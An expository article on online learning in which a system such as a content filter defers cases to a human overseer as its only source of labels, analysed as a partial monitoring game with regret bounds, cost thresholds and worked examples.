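# Deferral to a human as the only source of feedback in online learning

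## The deferral game: what the system does, loses and sees

In machine learning, deferral is an automated system's option of handing a case to a human instead of deciding it alone. In online learning, cases arrive one at a time, and the system must act on each before the next one comes, using what it has learned so far. Content filters, insurance software and diagnostic tools can all combine the two. The human, called the overseer, decides each deferred case, and the system learns the right answer from that decision. This is often the only feedback it gets. Each consultation adds to the system's loss but also gives it information about later cases. Researchers model this trade-off as a partial monitoring game, a repeated game in which what the learner observes is separate from what it loses.

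Content moderation shows how scarce that information can be. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for the second quarter of 2023: 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. That is about four million posts per reviewer per month, so software has to decide nearly all of them. The software keeps or removes each post and also picks which posts go to a human. Only reviewed posts get labels, and the system later learns from those posts. Lykouris and Weng call this selective sampling. From the learner's side, it is selective feedback, meaning feedback that exists only for the cases the system chose to defer.

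Complaints sometimes provide the missing feedback, but when a filter blocks a legitimate message, the recipient may never know that it existed. *Discrete Prediction Games with Arbitrary Feedback and Loss* (Piccolboni and Schindelhauer, 2000) likewise assumes that a factory that can check an item only by destroying it learns only from those tests, because customer feedback is "unavailable, late or unreliable".

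### One round

A simple example is a filter that must allow each incoming message, block it, or send it to a reviewer. The filter handles T messages in total, where T is called the horizon. Each round runs as follows.

1. A message arrives. It is either harmless (outcome 0) or harmful (outcome 1), and the filter does not know which.
2. The filter allows the message (answer 0), blocks it (answer 1) or defers it to the overseer.
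3. The filter incurs a loss: 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one, and c for a deferral, whatever the message turns out to be.
4. If the filter deferred, it receives the true label. If it answered, it receives nothing.

The last step is unusual. When the filter lets a scam through, the loss counts against it, but the filter receives no feedback about it and so cannot keep a running total of its losses.

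The number c is the deferral cost, on a scale where a wrong answer counts as 1. If a wrong decision costs a firm two pounds and a review costs thirty pence, c is 0.15. The game also assumes that the overseer is always right and replies at once, and that c is the same for every case. Real review teams meet none of these conditions exactly, though Lykouris and Weng note that a fixed cost and immediate feedback are the classical setup for learning to defer.

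As a further simplification, the messages have no visible features. The filter cannot tell one from another before acting, so it can only learn which action suits the stream as a whole. One can think of the stream as all the messages to which an existing classifier has given the same score. The classifier cannot separate these messages any further, so only labels can show whether they are mostly harmful.

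### The two matrices

A finite partial monitoring game consists of two tables with one row per action and one column per outcome. The loss matrix L gives what each action costs under each outcome. The feedback matrix H gives the symbol that the learner receives. The learner knows both tables before the first round; what it lacks is the sequence of outcomes. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, use a spam filter with a "don't know" option as their first example, and its two matrices, side by side, make up the base game:

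| Action | Loss if outcome 0 | Loss if outcome 1 | Feedback if outcome 0 | Feedback if outcome 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 0 (allow) | 0 | 1 | blank | blank |
| Answer 1 (block) | 1 | 0 | blank | blank |
| Defer | c | c | "harmless" | "harmful" |

The learner already knows which row it chose, so the symbols matter only in whether they differ within a row. Both answers have a constant row, so playing them yields no information. Deferral has two distinct symbols in its row, which makes it what Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, call a revealing action. With only two outcomes, an action reveals either the exact outcome or nothing.

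The same game appears in the literature under several names. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring*, call it costly matching pennies and write the overseer's labels as H and T, for heads and tails. Antos and colleagues describe an email classifier that plays the base game with c = 1, since it can request the correct label from the user at a loss of 1, the same as for a misclassification.

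### Regret

No algorithm can promise a small total loss, because the outcomes might be such that every action does badly. The usual measure is therefore regret: the learner's total loss minus that of the best single action, played in every round and chosen with hindsight. If Iₜ is the action in round t and Jₜ the outcome, then

Regret = Σₜ L(Iₜ, Jₜ) − minᵢ Σₜ L(i, Jₜ).

Suppose that T is 1,000, that 300 of the messages are harmful and that c is 0.4. The total loss is 300 for allowing everything, 400 for deferring everything and 700 for blocking everything, so the benchmark is 300. Suppose a filter defers the first 50 messages, for a loss of 20, and finds that 15 of them are harmful. It estimates that most of the stream is harmless and allows the remaining 950 messages, of which 285 are harmful. Its total loss is 305 and its regret is 5. A filter that blocks every message has a regret of 400.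 If 700 of the messages had been harmful, its regret would have been zero, but its records would have been the same, with a thousand blocked messages and no feedback on any of them.

The example favours the first filter in one respect, because its first 50 messages happened to resemble the rest. The standard theory doesn't assume this. Antos and colleagues let an opponent fix the whole sequence of outcomes in advance, in any order and with no statistical pattern. The learner can protect itself by randomising. If it followed a deterministic rule, an opponent who knew the rule could arrange for every answer to be wrong. But when a filter consults the human at random, the opponent cannot confine the harmful messages to stretches without consultations. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer's algorithm builds in this randomness by keeping the probability of every action above a minimum in every round,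 since an action that looks poor may still be worth playing for its feedback.

Minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm can guarantee, where the worst case is over all outcome sequences and the regret is averaged over the algorithm's random choices. It measures the difficulty of the game rather than the performance of a particular algorithm. Its growth with T matters most. If it grows more slowly than T, the learner's average loss per case can approach that of the best fixed action. If it grows in proportion to T, every learner faces some stream on which it loses, on average, at least a fixed amount more per case than the best fixed action, however large T is.

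The best *fixed* action may seem an undemanding benchmark, since no one would deploy a filter that allows everything. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer reply that this action is chosen with knowledge of the whole sequence, which no learner has, and that their result extends to a finite set of arbitrary predictors. Their reply seems adequate when the cases are indistinguishable. It is weaker when a sensible rule would answer some cases and defer others, because such a rule is then the natural benchmark.

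### Full information and bandits

Most research on online learning deals with games that give the learner more feedback. In a full-information game, every row of the feedback matrix has a different symbol for each outcome, so the learner finds out what happened whichever action it took. A filter would have full information if someone audited every message at the end of the day. Learning is then quick. Antos and colleagues recall that with N actions, T cases and losses between 0 and 1, a randomised algorithm can keep its expected regret below √(T ln(N)/2), which is about 74 for three actions and 10,000 cases.

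In a bandit game, the learner observes only the loss of the action it took. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) defines this game by the equation L = H, meaning that the feedback is the loss. Deferral is not a bandit problem, though people often describe it as one. If the base game had bandit feedback, a filter that allowed a message would observe a loss of 1 if the message was harmful and 0 if it was harmless, so answering would reveal the label. Deferring would produce a loss of c in both cases and reveal nothing. Under selective feedback, the label is revealed only when the filter defers.

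This reversal works only with two labels. With ten, a system that learns only that its answer was wrong still has nine candidates left. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies that case. After making a prediction, its learner finds out only whether it was right. After deferring to one of several experts, it observes whether that expert was correct and what the consultation cost. The paper contrasts this with the usual offline training of deferral systems, where the true label and the correctness of every expert are available for each training example. A system in the deferral game starts without such a dataset and must build one from its own consultations.

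### The opposite convention

Some of the best-known work on online abstention reverses the feedback. In *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017), the learner sees the true label only when it predicts. In each round, it chooses one of K pairs, each with a predictor and a rule for when to abstain. If the chosen pair predicts, the learner can compute what all K pairs would have lost. If the pair abstains, the learner knows only the losses of the pairs that would also have abstained, each of which is c.

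The change strongly affects both how fast the system learns and how it can fail. For a finite set of pairs, Cortes and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret is at most √(2(c² + 1)T ln K), even against arbitrary sequences, where c is the penalty for abstaining. Moving c from 0 to 1 raises that bound by a factor of √2 and doesn't change its growth in T. The penalty has little effect on the speed of learning because the learner sees a label whenever it predicts. In the base game, the system must defer, and incur the penalty, to get a label, and Lattimore and Szepesvári show that regret grows at a faster rate once c exceeds one half. A learner in the setting of Cortes and colleagues stops seeing labels if it abstains too much. In the base game, a confident system that has stopped deferring gets no labels, so it can be wrong indefinitely without any sign of it.

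In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021), the system receives the label if and only if it abstains. Gangrade and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Cortes and colleagues to the different situations each group had in mind. In the setting of Cortes and colleagues, a user receives the abstention and no feedback follows, as when a voice assistant says it did not understand or an advertiser declines to bid for a slot. In the setting of Gangrade and colleagues, an abstention calls in a better and more expensive process, as when a small device queries a model in the cloud or a security system asks for human review instead of deciding whether to raise the alarm. Gangrade and colleagues consider both settings reasonable and say it is unclear what either set of results implies for the other.

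| Setting | After an answer | After a deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | the label | the label |
| Bandit version of the base game | own loss, hence the label | c, hence nothing about the label |
| Cortes and colleagues | the label | nothing about the label |
| Gangrade and colleagues, and the base game | nothing | the label |
| *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* | right or wrong | whether the expert was right, and the cost |

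Some applications don't fit neatly into one setting. Both groups use the example of a doctor who orders further tests instead of making a diagnosis. It fits Gangrade and colleagues better, since tests are meant to provide information, although a doctor who sees the patient again may also learn whether the first diagnosis was right. Cortes and colleagues also mention a self-driving car that returns control to the driver. If the car records what the driver then does, the handover also provides labels. Which setting applies depends on which actions give the system the true label, and that is partly a design choice. For example, if a moderation team's verdicts never reach the training data, the filter gets no feedback after a deferral.

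### Where the game comes from

The oldest problem related to the deferral game is apple tasting. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) introduced it as a variant of online learning in which the learner gets feedback only when it accepts an instance. In Antos and colleagues' orchard version, a grower either sells an apple unexamined or tastes it. The grower loses 1 by selling a rotten apple or by tasting a healthy one, which can then no longer be sold. Tasting reveals the outcome, as deferral does, but tasting a rotten apple incurs no loss because the grower should not have sold it anyway. Tasting is also one of the learner's two answers, whereas deferral is a third action that incurs a loss of c on every case.

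Label-efficient prediction comes closer. *Some Label Efficient Learning Results* (Helmbold and Panizza, 1997) considers settings where a program can collect documents or speech samples automatically, but labelling them takes expensive human expertise. The learner first predicts and then decides whether to ask for the label. Helmbold and Panizza count a mistake only when the prediction is wrong and the learner did not ask, because a system that asks can wait for the reply before acting. Under this rule, asking for a label is the same as deferring the case. They count mistakes and requests separately, whereas the base game adds them together at the exchange rate c. They also assume that at least one of the learner's advisers is always right. *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) later gave matching upper and lower bounds on regret for a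 forecaster that can request only a limited number of labels.

The two-matrix form comes from Piccolboni and Schindelhauer, who called the separation of feedback from reward the most notable feature of their approach. They proved that for every finite game, either some algorithm has regret of at most order T^(3/4), up to a logarithmic factor, or every algorithm has regret proportional to T in the worst case. *Regret minimization under partial monitoring* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2006) improved the first bound to T^(2/3) and showed that no general method can do better. Its proof of the lower bound used the email classifier that incurs a loss of 1 when it requests a label, so the deferral game was the first known example of a learnable problem that is strictly harder than a bandit.

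This form of the game lets us study three practical questions about a system that learns from its overseer: how many cases it must defer before it does nearly as well as the best fixed action, how large the loss from deferring must be before the need to defer for labels slows learning, and what the system can still achieve when the overseer is unavailable. In that last case, the base game loses its third row, which leaves only blanks in the feedback matrix, and no algorithm can keep its worst-case regret from growing in proportion to T.

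## When deferral pays for itself and when it only buys information

In the base game, consultation starts to slow learning once its cost c exceeds one half. Below one half, deferring is sometimes the best of the three actions, and the filter can then collect labels without any extra expected loss. Above one half, tossing a coin between allowing and blocking has a lower expected loss than deferring, so the only reason to consult the overseer is to get information. Antos and colleagues showed that the same distinction separates fast learning from slow learning in almost every game with two outcomes.

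### Four rates of regret

They sorted two-outcome games by how fast minimax regret grows with the horizon T, and found only four possibilities.

| Class | Minimax regret | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | One action is at least as good as every other, whatever the outcome |
| Easy | about √T | Every close choice involves an action that reveals the outcome |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | Some close choice involves only non-revealing actions, but another action reveals the outcome |
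| Hopeless | T | No action reveals the outcome, and no action is always best |

Here "about" means up to factors logarithmic in T. Over a million cases, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, before multiplying by constants that depend on the game. No game in the theorem has a rate between these two, such as T^0.6.

Outside the trivial class, no game allows regret to grow more slowly than √T, even if every action reveals the outcome. Suppose two actions tie when a certain proportion of messages is harmful, and the true proportion lies a small distance ε to one side of that point. A learner needs about 1/ε² labels to find out which side. If ε is around 1/√T, a learner that sees all T labels still can't tell reliably, so it takes the worse action in a sizeable share of rounds and loses about ε each time. Its total regret is then about T × 1/√T = √T.

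### Loss vectors as points in the plane

The boundary between easy and hard games is clearest in a plot. Each action is a point whose horizontal coordinate is its loss on a harmless message and whose vertical coordinate is its loss on a harmful one. In the base game, allowing is at (0, 1), blocking at (1, 0) and deferring at (c, c). A learner that picks at random between two actions has expected losses on the straight segment between their points. For example, a fair coin toss between allowing and blocking gives (1/2, 1/2).

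Antos and colleagues call an action dominated if, for every probability of the two outcomes, some action with different losses does at least as well. Equivalently, some mixture of other actions has a loss no higher than this action's under either outcome. In the drawing, the non-dominated actions are the corners of the lower-left boundary of the region that the points span. Read from left to right, they form a chain. As the proportion of harmful messages rises from 0 to 1, the best fixed action moves along the chain one step at a time, so a close choice is always between neighbours.

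The separation condition holds if every pair of neighbours in the chain includes a revealing action. A game with at least two non-dominated actions is easy when this condition holds. It is hard when the condition fails but some action, possibly a dominated one, reveals the outcome.

When two neighbouring actions are nearly tied, the learner loses little by playing either. If one of them reveals the outcome, the learner can play it often and gather labels with almost no added regret. If neither does, the learner has to get labels by playing a third action, which is worse than both by a fixed amount however close the tie is. The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing this fixed loss against the value of the labels.

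### The threshold at one half

Let p be the proportion of harmful messages. The average loss per message is p for allowing, 1 − p for blocking and c for deferring. Deferring is the best fixed action when p lies between c and 1 − c, a range that has positive width only if c is below one half. At c = 0.15, for example, deferring every message is the best fixed policy for any stream that is between 15% and 85% harmful. As p rises, the best action changes from allowing to deferring to blocking. The game is easy because deferring, which provides feedback, lies between the two actions that provide none.

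Lattimore and Szepesvári use the case c = 1/4 to show how wasteful guessing can be in this range. Take an algorithm that allows with probability 45%, blocks with probability 45% and defers with probability 10%. Its expected loss is 0.475, whatever the message is. If it always deferred, its expected loss would fall to 0.25 and it would get a label every time. Their algorithm automatically shifts probability from guessing to deferral in this way and, in this game, never assigns positive probability to both allowing and blocking in the same round. Earlier algorithms for easy games against an adversary did not have this property.

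For c above one half, the point (c, c) lies above the segment between the two answers, so the coin toss beats deferral under both outcomes. The chain shrinks to allowing and blocking, neither of which gives feedback, so minimax regret grows as T^(2/3). The email classifier of Antos and colleagues falls in this class because it has c = 1, and asking for a label never does better than either guess in that round. When c = 0, the game is trivial, because a learner that always defers has no regret.

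The exponent jumps at c = 0.5, but performance over a moderate horizon need not change sharply there. At c = 0.51, a consultation loses only 0.01 more than a coin toss, so the difference in growth takes many cases to show. The hard rate also describes a worst case in which harmful and harmless messages are almost evenly balanced. Bartók and colleagues found that regret of about √T is possible even in hard games if outcomes are drawn independently from a fixed, "benign" distribution. In the base game with c above 0.5, a stream that is 5% harmful should be much easier than one that is 49% harmful, since a few labels are enough to show which answer is better.

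### A cost of exactly one half

At c = 1/2, the deferral point lies on the segment between the two answers. Deferral ties with both when exactly half the messages are harmful and loses to one otherwise, so it is never the only best action. Antos and colleagues call such an action degenerate, and they excluded games with a degenerate revealing action from their theorem. For one such game, they could show only that the regret lies between √T and T^(2/3), and they did not know whether some of these games have an intermediate rate. They conjectured that the theorem would hold unchanged if revealing degenerate actions counted as part of the chain. Deferral would then separate the two answers at c = 1/2, and the game would be easy.

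Later work confirmed this for the base game. In *Minimax Regret of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games in Stochastic Environments*, Bartók, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) classified all finite games whose outcomes are drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. Degenerate games against an adversary stayed open until 2018, when Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification. They state that minimax regret for the spam filter is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, whenever 0 < c ≤ 1/2.

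These general classifications replace the separation condition with two conditions that apply to any number of outcomes. Both concern whether the learner can estimate the difference in loss between two actions a and b from the feedback it receives. A pair is globally observable if there is a function v of the action and its feedback symbol such that, for every outcome j,

L(a, j) − L(b, j) = Σₖ v(k, H(k, j)),

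where the sum runs over all actions k. If such a function exists, a learner that plays every action with some positive probability can estimate the difference without bias. It takes the value of v for the action and symbol it has just seen, and divides by the probability with which it chose that action.

Local observability applies to pairs of neighbouring actions, which with two outcomes are neighbours in the chain. The pair a and b must satisfy the same equation, but v may use only a, b and actions whose losses are a mixture of theirs. In effect, the learner must be able to compare the two neighbours without incurring extra loss. A game is easy if every pair of neighbours is locally observable, and hard if every pair is globally observable but at least one is not locally observable.

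In the base game, the loss from allowing minus the loss from blocking is −1 on a harmless message and +1 on a harmful one. Allowing and blocking produce only blank feedback, which can't be used to estimate this difference. Deferral reveals the overseer's label, so v can be set to −1 when the label is "harmless" and +1 when it is "harmful". The pair is therefore globally observable at every c. When c exceeds 1/2, deferral has a higher loss than an equal mixture of the two answers, so local observability fails. When c equals 1/2, deferral has the same losses as that mixture, and local observability holds. When c is below 1/2, the two answers are no longer neighbours of each other, but each is a neighbour of deferral.

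An algorithm still has to exploit this at c = 1/2. An older method, NeighborhoodWatch, would defer there only at a small fixed rate, and Lattimore and Szepesvári note that such non-adaptive exploration can't achieve the √T rate in general. Their revised version moves equal amounts of probability from allowing and blocking to deferral. This leaves the expected loss unchanged, because deferring has the same expected loss as a coin toss. The amount is proportional to the smaller of the two probabilities, so the algorithm defers more when the two are close and less when one is much larger. Their paper also corrected a mistake in two earlier analyses, which had exchanged an expectation and a maximum.

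These papers define domination differently. Antos and colleagues (2011) count degenerate actions as dominated, whereas the later papers, by Bartók and colleagues and by Lattimore and Szepesvári, call an action dominated only if it is never optimal, even in a tie. All of them class deferral at c = 1/2 as degenerate, so it is dominated in the 2011 paper but not in the later ones.

The older bounds for easy games had constants that could be arbitrarily large when the cost c was just below one half. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, removed both this problem and the logarithmic factor for easy games without degenerate actions. Their bound is m k^(3/2) √(2T ln k), where k is the number of actions and m is the largest number of different symbols that one action can produce. The base game has k = 3 and m = 2, so its minimax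 regret is at most about 15.4√T for every c below one half. Because the bound does not depend on c, the game doesn't become arbitrarily difficult as c approaches one half from below. The proof shows that an algorithm achieving this bound exists but does not construct one. Their explicit algorithm, the one that avoids wasteful guessing at c = 1/4, has a bound about two and a half times as large.

### More than two labels

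With more than two labels, learning can be slow even when deferral is the best action for some streams. Consider a system that sorts cases into ten categories, loses 1 for a wrong category and c for a deferral, and receives the correct category only when it defers. Random guessing among ten categories is wrong 90% of the time, which suggests that the threshold should rise from 0.5 to 0.9. At c = 0.6, deferral is the best fixed action whenever no category makes up more than 40% of the stream, and no mixture of guesses does as well as deferral under every outcome.

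The threshold is still one half. Antos and colleagues point out that the full game is at least as hard as the game in which the opponent uses only two of the outcomes. An opponent who sends only cases from categories 3 and 7 recreates the base game with c = 0.6, which is hard. When c is below one half, the difficulty disappears, because a category can beat deferral only if it makes up more than half the stream, and two categories can't both do that. Every close choice then involves deferral. Learning is slow when two unreviewed answers are nearly tied for best, which can happen whether or not deferral is useful elsewhere.

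### Unequal errors

Wrongly allowing a message and wrongly blocking one rarely do the same damage. Suppose that allowing a harmful message costs a, and blocking a harmless one costs b. Allowing is now the point (0, a), blocking is (b, 0) and deferral is still (c, c). A filter that blocks with probability a/(a + b) and allows otherwise has an expected loss of ab/(a + b) under either outcome. Deferral is therefore dominated once

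c > ab/(a + b).

With a = b = 1, the threshold is the familiar one half. With a = 10 and b = 1, it is 10/11, or about 0.91. The mixture that matches deferral at that threshold blocks each message with probability 10/11, so it loses 1 with probability 10/11 on a harmless message and 10 with probability 1/11 on a harmful one.

Below the threshold, deferral is the best fixed action when the proportion of harmful messages lies between c/a and 1 − c/b. With the same error costs, that range is 5% to 50% at a review cost of 0.5 and 8% to 20% at 0.8. At the threshold, the range shrinks to a single point, where one message in eleven is harmful.

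The threshold always lies below the smaller of the two error costs. Raising a from 10 to 10,000 moves it only from 0.91 to 0.9999. When the system can safely block, and a review costs more than a wrongly blocked message, blocking everything costs less than reviewing everything, however bad the harm. If both kinds of error are serious, as when wrongly refusing a treatment is about as bad as wrongly approving it, the threshold rises with them, reaching 5 at a = b = 10.

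The same drawing also covers reviews whose cost depends on whether the message is harmful, perhaps because harmful material takes longer to assess. If a review costs c₀ for a harmless message and c₁ for a harmful one, deferral is dominated once c₀/b + c₁/a exceeds 1. Deferral can therefore still be worthwhile when reviewing harmful messages has a high cost, if reviewing harmless ones has a low cost. With a = 10 and b = 1, a review could cost 0.2 for harmless messages and up to 8 for harmful ones without deferral being dominated.

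### Accepting or deferring

Some systems may give only one answer without review. For example, claims software might be allowed to pay a claim but not to refuse one, so it must pass every doubtful claim to an assessor. This gives a game with two actions, accept and defer. Let outcome 0 be a valid claim and outcome 1 an invalid one.

Antos and colleagues simplify such games by using the fact that regret stays the same if the learner's loss and the benchmark's loss change by the same amount for a given outcome. One can therefore subtract the "accept" row from both rows of the loss matrix.

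| Action | Original loss, outcome 0 | Original loss, outcome 1 | Adjusted loss, outcome 0 | Adjusted loss, outcome 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | c | c | c | c − 1 |

After the subtraction, accepting always has a loss of 0, which the learner knows without any feedback. Deferring has a loss of c on a valid claim and c − 1 on an invalid one, and the learner finds out which from the overseer's label. The learner therefore knows its adjusted loss after either action. This is a one-armed bandit, a bandit game in which one of two options has a known, constant loss. Its minimax regret is of order √T for any c strictly between 0 and 1. The cases c = 0 and c ≥ 1 are trivial, because the learner should always defer in the first and always accept in the second.

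A review that costs 0.7 thus slows learning in the game with three actions, where the learner must also choose between two unreviewed actions, but not in the game with two. With two actions, the learner only has to decide whether to accept or defer. If accepting is much better, a few reviews show this, and if the two are nearly equal, further reviews add little regret. With three actions, allowing and blocking may be almost equally good, and each review needed to tell them apart costs about 0.2 more than either.

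Taking away an action can lower a system's regret without improving its performance, because it also weakens the benchmark used to measure regret. If 90% of claims are invalid and c is 0.7, the best policy for software that can only accept or defer loses 0.7 per claim, while software that could also refuse claims by itself could lose as little as 0.1. Over a thousand claims, the software that cannot refuse loses about 700 in total even if its regret is zero. Lower regret in this case means that the system quickly learns to do nearly as well as the weaker benchmark.

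The two-action game is also a building block for the base game when c, the loss from a review, is below one half. Antos and colleagues' AppleTree algorithm splits a longer chain of actions into overlapping pairs, which here are allow-or-defer and defer-or-block. It estimates the proportion of harmful messages from the labels it gets by deferring, and gives more weight to labels it was unlikely to get. For example, a harmful message that it deferred with probability one in ten counts as ten.

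At c = 0.2, the ties lie at 20% and 80%, and AppleTree sets its switching points at 40% and 60%. It plays allow-or-defer until its estimate rises above 60%, then defer-or-block until the estimate falls below 40%. At each switch it restarts the method for the pair it is about to play, because old totals could make it too slow to adapt. It makes few switches because the estimate has to cross the whole gap each time, and an average over many rounds moves slowly. In general the gap is (1 − 2c)/3, which shrinks to zero at c = 1/2, so this argument cannot cover that degenerate case.

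### Apple tasting, with and without visible features

AppleTree is named after apple tasting, in which a grower either sells an apple unexamined or tastes it. Relative to selling, tasting a healthy apple loses 1 and tasting a rotten one gains 1. These are exactly twice the adjusted losses of accept-or-defer at c = 1/2, so the two games differ only in scale. Apple tasting is in the easy class because both actions are non-dominated and tasting reveals the outcome. Antos and colleagues derived a √T rate for it, which they believed was new.

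In this version all apples look alike. More recent work lets the learner see a description of each case before it answers, and compares the learner with the best rule in a given class instead of the best fixed action. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that answers 0 or 1 and sees the true label only if it answers 1. The paper measures the richness of the class by its Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case when it sees every label and some rule in the class is always right. If the dimension is D and the class need not contain a perfect rule, minimax regret over T rounds lies between √(DT/8) and 3√(DT ln T). This answered a question Helmbold and colleagues had left open.

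When some rule in the class is always right, the number of mistakes with full feedback is either bounded by a constant or proportional to T. Raman and colleagues show that in apple tasting it can also grow as √T. Two classes, both with Littlestone dimension 1, show how this happens. In the first, each rule gives label 0 to a single item out of infinitely many and label 1 to the rest. A learner that answers 1 until the exception appears sees every label, makes one mistake, and then knows the rule. In the second, each rule gives label 1 to a single item and label 0 to the rest. A learner that answers 0 sees no labels, so if the exceptional item keeps returning, it keeps making the same mistake without finding out. To avoid this, it has to answer 1 on items that almost all have label 0.

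Silent mistakes already caused the √T term in the original work of Helmbold and colleagues, who showed how to convert a full-feedback learner into one for apple tasting. If the original learner wrongly answers 1 at most M₊ times and wrongly answers 0 at most M₋ times, the converted learner makes at most M₊ + 2√(T M₋) mistakes on average. With 10,000 cases, five visible mistakes (M₊) and one silent mistake (M₋), the bound is 205, and 200 of that comes from the silent mistake.

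The learner can avoid the problem when the class is finite and one of its rules is always right. It answers 1 whenever any rule that still fits the evidence would. When it answers 0, all the remaining rules agree, so it is right. Every mistake therefore happens on an answer of 1, where the learner sees the label and rules out at least one rule. The number of mistakes stays below the number of rules, however long the stream. The existence of an always-right rule is a strong assumption about real data.

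In all of these results, an opponent chooses the order of the cases. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) give the learner all n cases at the start and let it choose which to handle next, as a company might choose which applicants to interview. If some rule in the class is perfect, four rates are then possible: constant, at most logarithmic in n, about √n, and n. They also cite Chase and Mehalel (2025), who found that in the usual setting, where the opponent sets the order, deterministic learners do worse than randomised ones by a factor of √(log T).

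Letting the learner choose the order of cases can greatly reduce its mistakes. Suppose each case has a risk score, and the true rule gives label 1 to every case above some unknown cut-off. An opponent who controls the order can keep presenting scores from the middle of the range still in doubt, and can force mistakes in proportion to the number of cases. A learner that controls the order can start from the highest score, answer 1 until it sees its first label of 0, and then answer 0 for the rest, making at most one mistake. For the class in which a single item has label 1, however, the results of Devale and colleagues still give a rate of about √n, because no order helps the learner find that item. The method also needs a backlog to choose from, so it doesn't help a filter that has to act on each message before the next one arrives.

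## How many consultations learning requires

When the penalty for a consultation is more than half the penalty for an error, the filter in the base game consults the overseer only to get the label. In the worst case, it needs on the order of T^(2/3) labels for a stream of T messages, or roughly 10,000 for a million messages if a consultation and an error carry the same penalty. If the messages are independent and one answer is clearly better, several hundred labels can be enough.

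The worst case is a stream in which harmful and harmless messages are almost equally common. Either answer then incurs an average loss of about 1/2 per message, while a consultation incurs a loss of c. In this section, k = c − 1/2 is the extra loss incurred to obtain one label.

### Two streams that are hard to tell apart

Suppose the filter receives messages from one of two streams, with no indication of which. In the first, each message is independently harmful with probability 1/2 + ε, so blocking is the better answer. In the second, the probability is 1/2 − ε, so allowing is better. In both streams, the worse answer's expected loss is 2ε higher per message.

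The filter can identify the stream only from labels, and it needs about 1/ε² of them to settle a near tie, because the harmful share in a sample of n labels typically differs from the true probability by about 1/(2√n). For ε = 0.01, it needs about 10,000 labels. The random error is then about half a percentage point, while the streams differ by two points.

Antos and colleagues used this to bound how differently any learner can behave in the two streams. If a learner defers n times on average, the expected number of times it plays a given action can differ between the streams by at most T√(Dn/2). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly samples distinguish two distributions, and it is about 8ε² for these streams. With ε = 0.01 and 100 deferrals, the difference is at most a fifth of all rounds. A filter that blocks 90% of messages when 51% are harmful must then block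 at least 70% when only 49% are.

A filter that can't tell the streams apart gives the worse answer about half the time in at least one of them, and loses about εT. If it makes n consultations, the hardest streams for it have ε near 1/√n, where the labels just fail to settle the question. Its regret is then about

kn + T/√n.

The first term is the loss from requesting labels, and the second is the loss from the uncertainty that remains after receiving them. The sum is smallest at n = (T/2k)^(2/3), where it is of order k^(1/3)T^(2/3).

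This derivation treats n as fixed in advance, but a real learner can stop or continue depending on the labels it sees. The full proof therefore fixes ε first, at the order of T^(−1/3), and counts deferrals on average. On these two streams, a learner that defers far more than T^(2/3) times loses too much on consultations, and one that defers far less often gives too many wrong answers. Keeping the constants gives a worst-case regret of at least about 0.47 k^(1/3)T^(2/3) for every algorithm in the base game. Lattimore and Szepesvári also used two random streams to prove a lower bound of order T^(2/3) for all hard games with finitely many outcomes. Regret of order √T is possible against some benchmarks that themselves defer.

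### Consultations for a million cases and for a billion

At c = 1, a review is penalized as much as an error, so k is 1/2 and the formula reduces to n = T^(2/3). The number of consultations therefore grows more slowly than the number of messages. A million messages require about 10,000 consultations, or 1%, and a billion messages require about a million, or 0.1%.

For a million messages at c = 1, the two terms compare as follows.

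| Consultations | Loss from consulting | Loss from undecided cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 31,600 | 32,100 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 3,200 | 53,200 |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates because the derivation drops constants. With the constants included, the lower bound for the same game is 3,750, a quarter of the 15,000 in the table.

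The term T/√n also gives the number of labels needed for a given accuracy. To keep the average loss from wrong answers within 0.01 per message, the filter needs about 10,000 labels, whether T is a million or a billion. A longer horizon calls for more labels only because a smaller loss per message then justifies the extra consultations.

Lowering c, the loss added by each consultation, increases the best number of consultations and reduces the regret. At c = 0.6, k falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the best number of consultations for a million messages rises from 10,000 to about 29,000, and the total loss falls from 15,000 to about 8,800. At c = 5, which might describe a specialist's review of a minor decision, the best number is about 2,300. These counts assume a loss per consultation, and a hard cap on consultations is a separate constraint.

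The formula fails as k approaches zero. For a million messages, it gives one consultation per message at c = 0.5005 and more consultations than messages below that. It also implies that regret shrinks to zero, although a learner that sees every label still has regret of order √T. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (Tsuchiya and Ito, 2024) gives a bound for a related bandit game in which the learner incurs a penalty s for each loss it observes. With N actions, the paper's algorithm has worst-case regret of order (sN ln N)^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √(T ln N). The penalty again enters with the power 1/3, and the second term, which the formula lacks, remains when s is zero.

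### Deferring at random

A simple algorithm achieves the T^(2/3) rate.

1. The filter keeps a weight for each answer, and both weights start at 1.
2. For each message, it defers with a small probability α. Otherwise it picks an answer at random, in proportion to the weights.
3. After a deferral, it works out from the label what each answer would have lost and divides that loss by α. In every other round it records an estimated loss of 0 for both answers.
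4. It multiplies each answer's weight by e^(−η × estimated loss), where η is a learning rate that sets how strongly one label counts.

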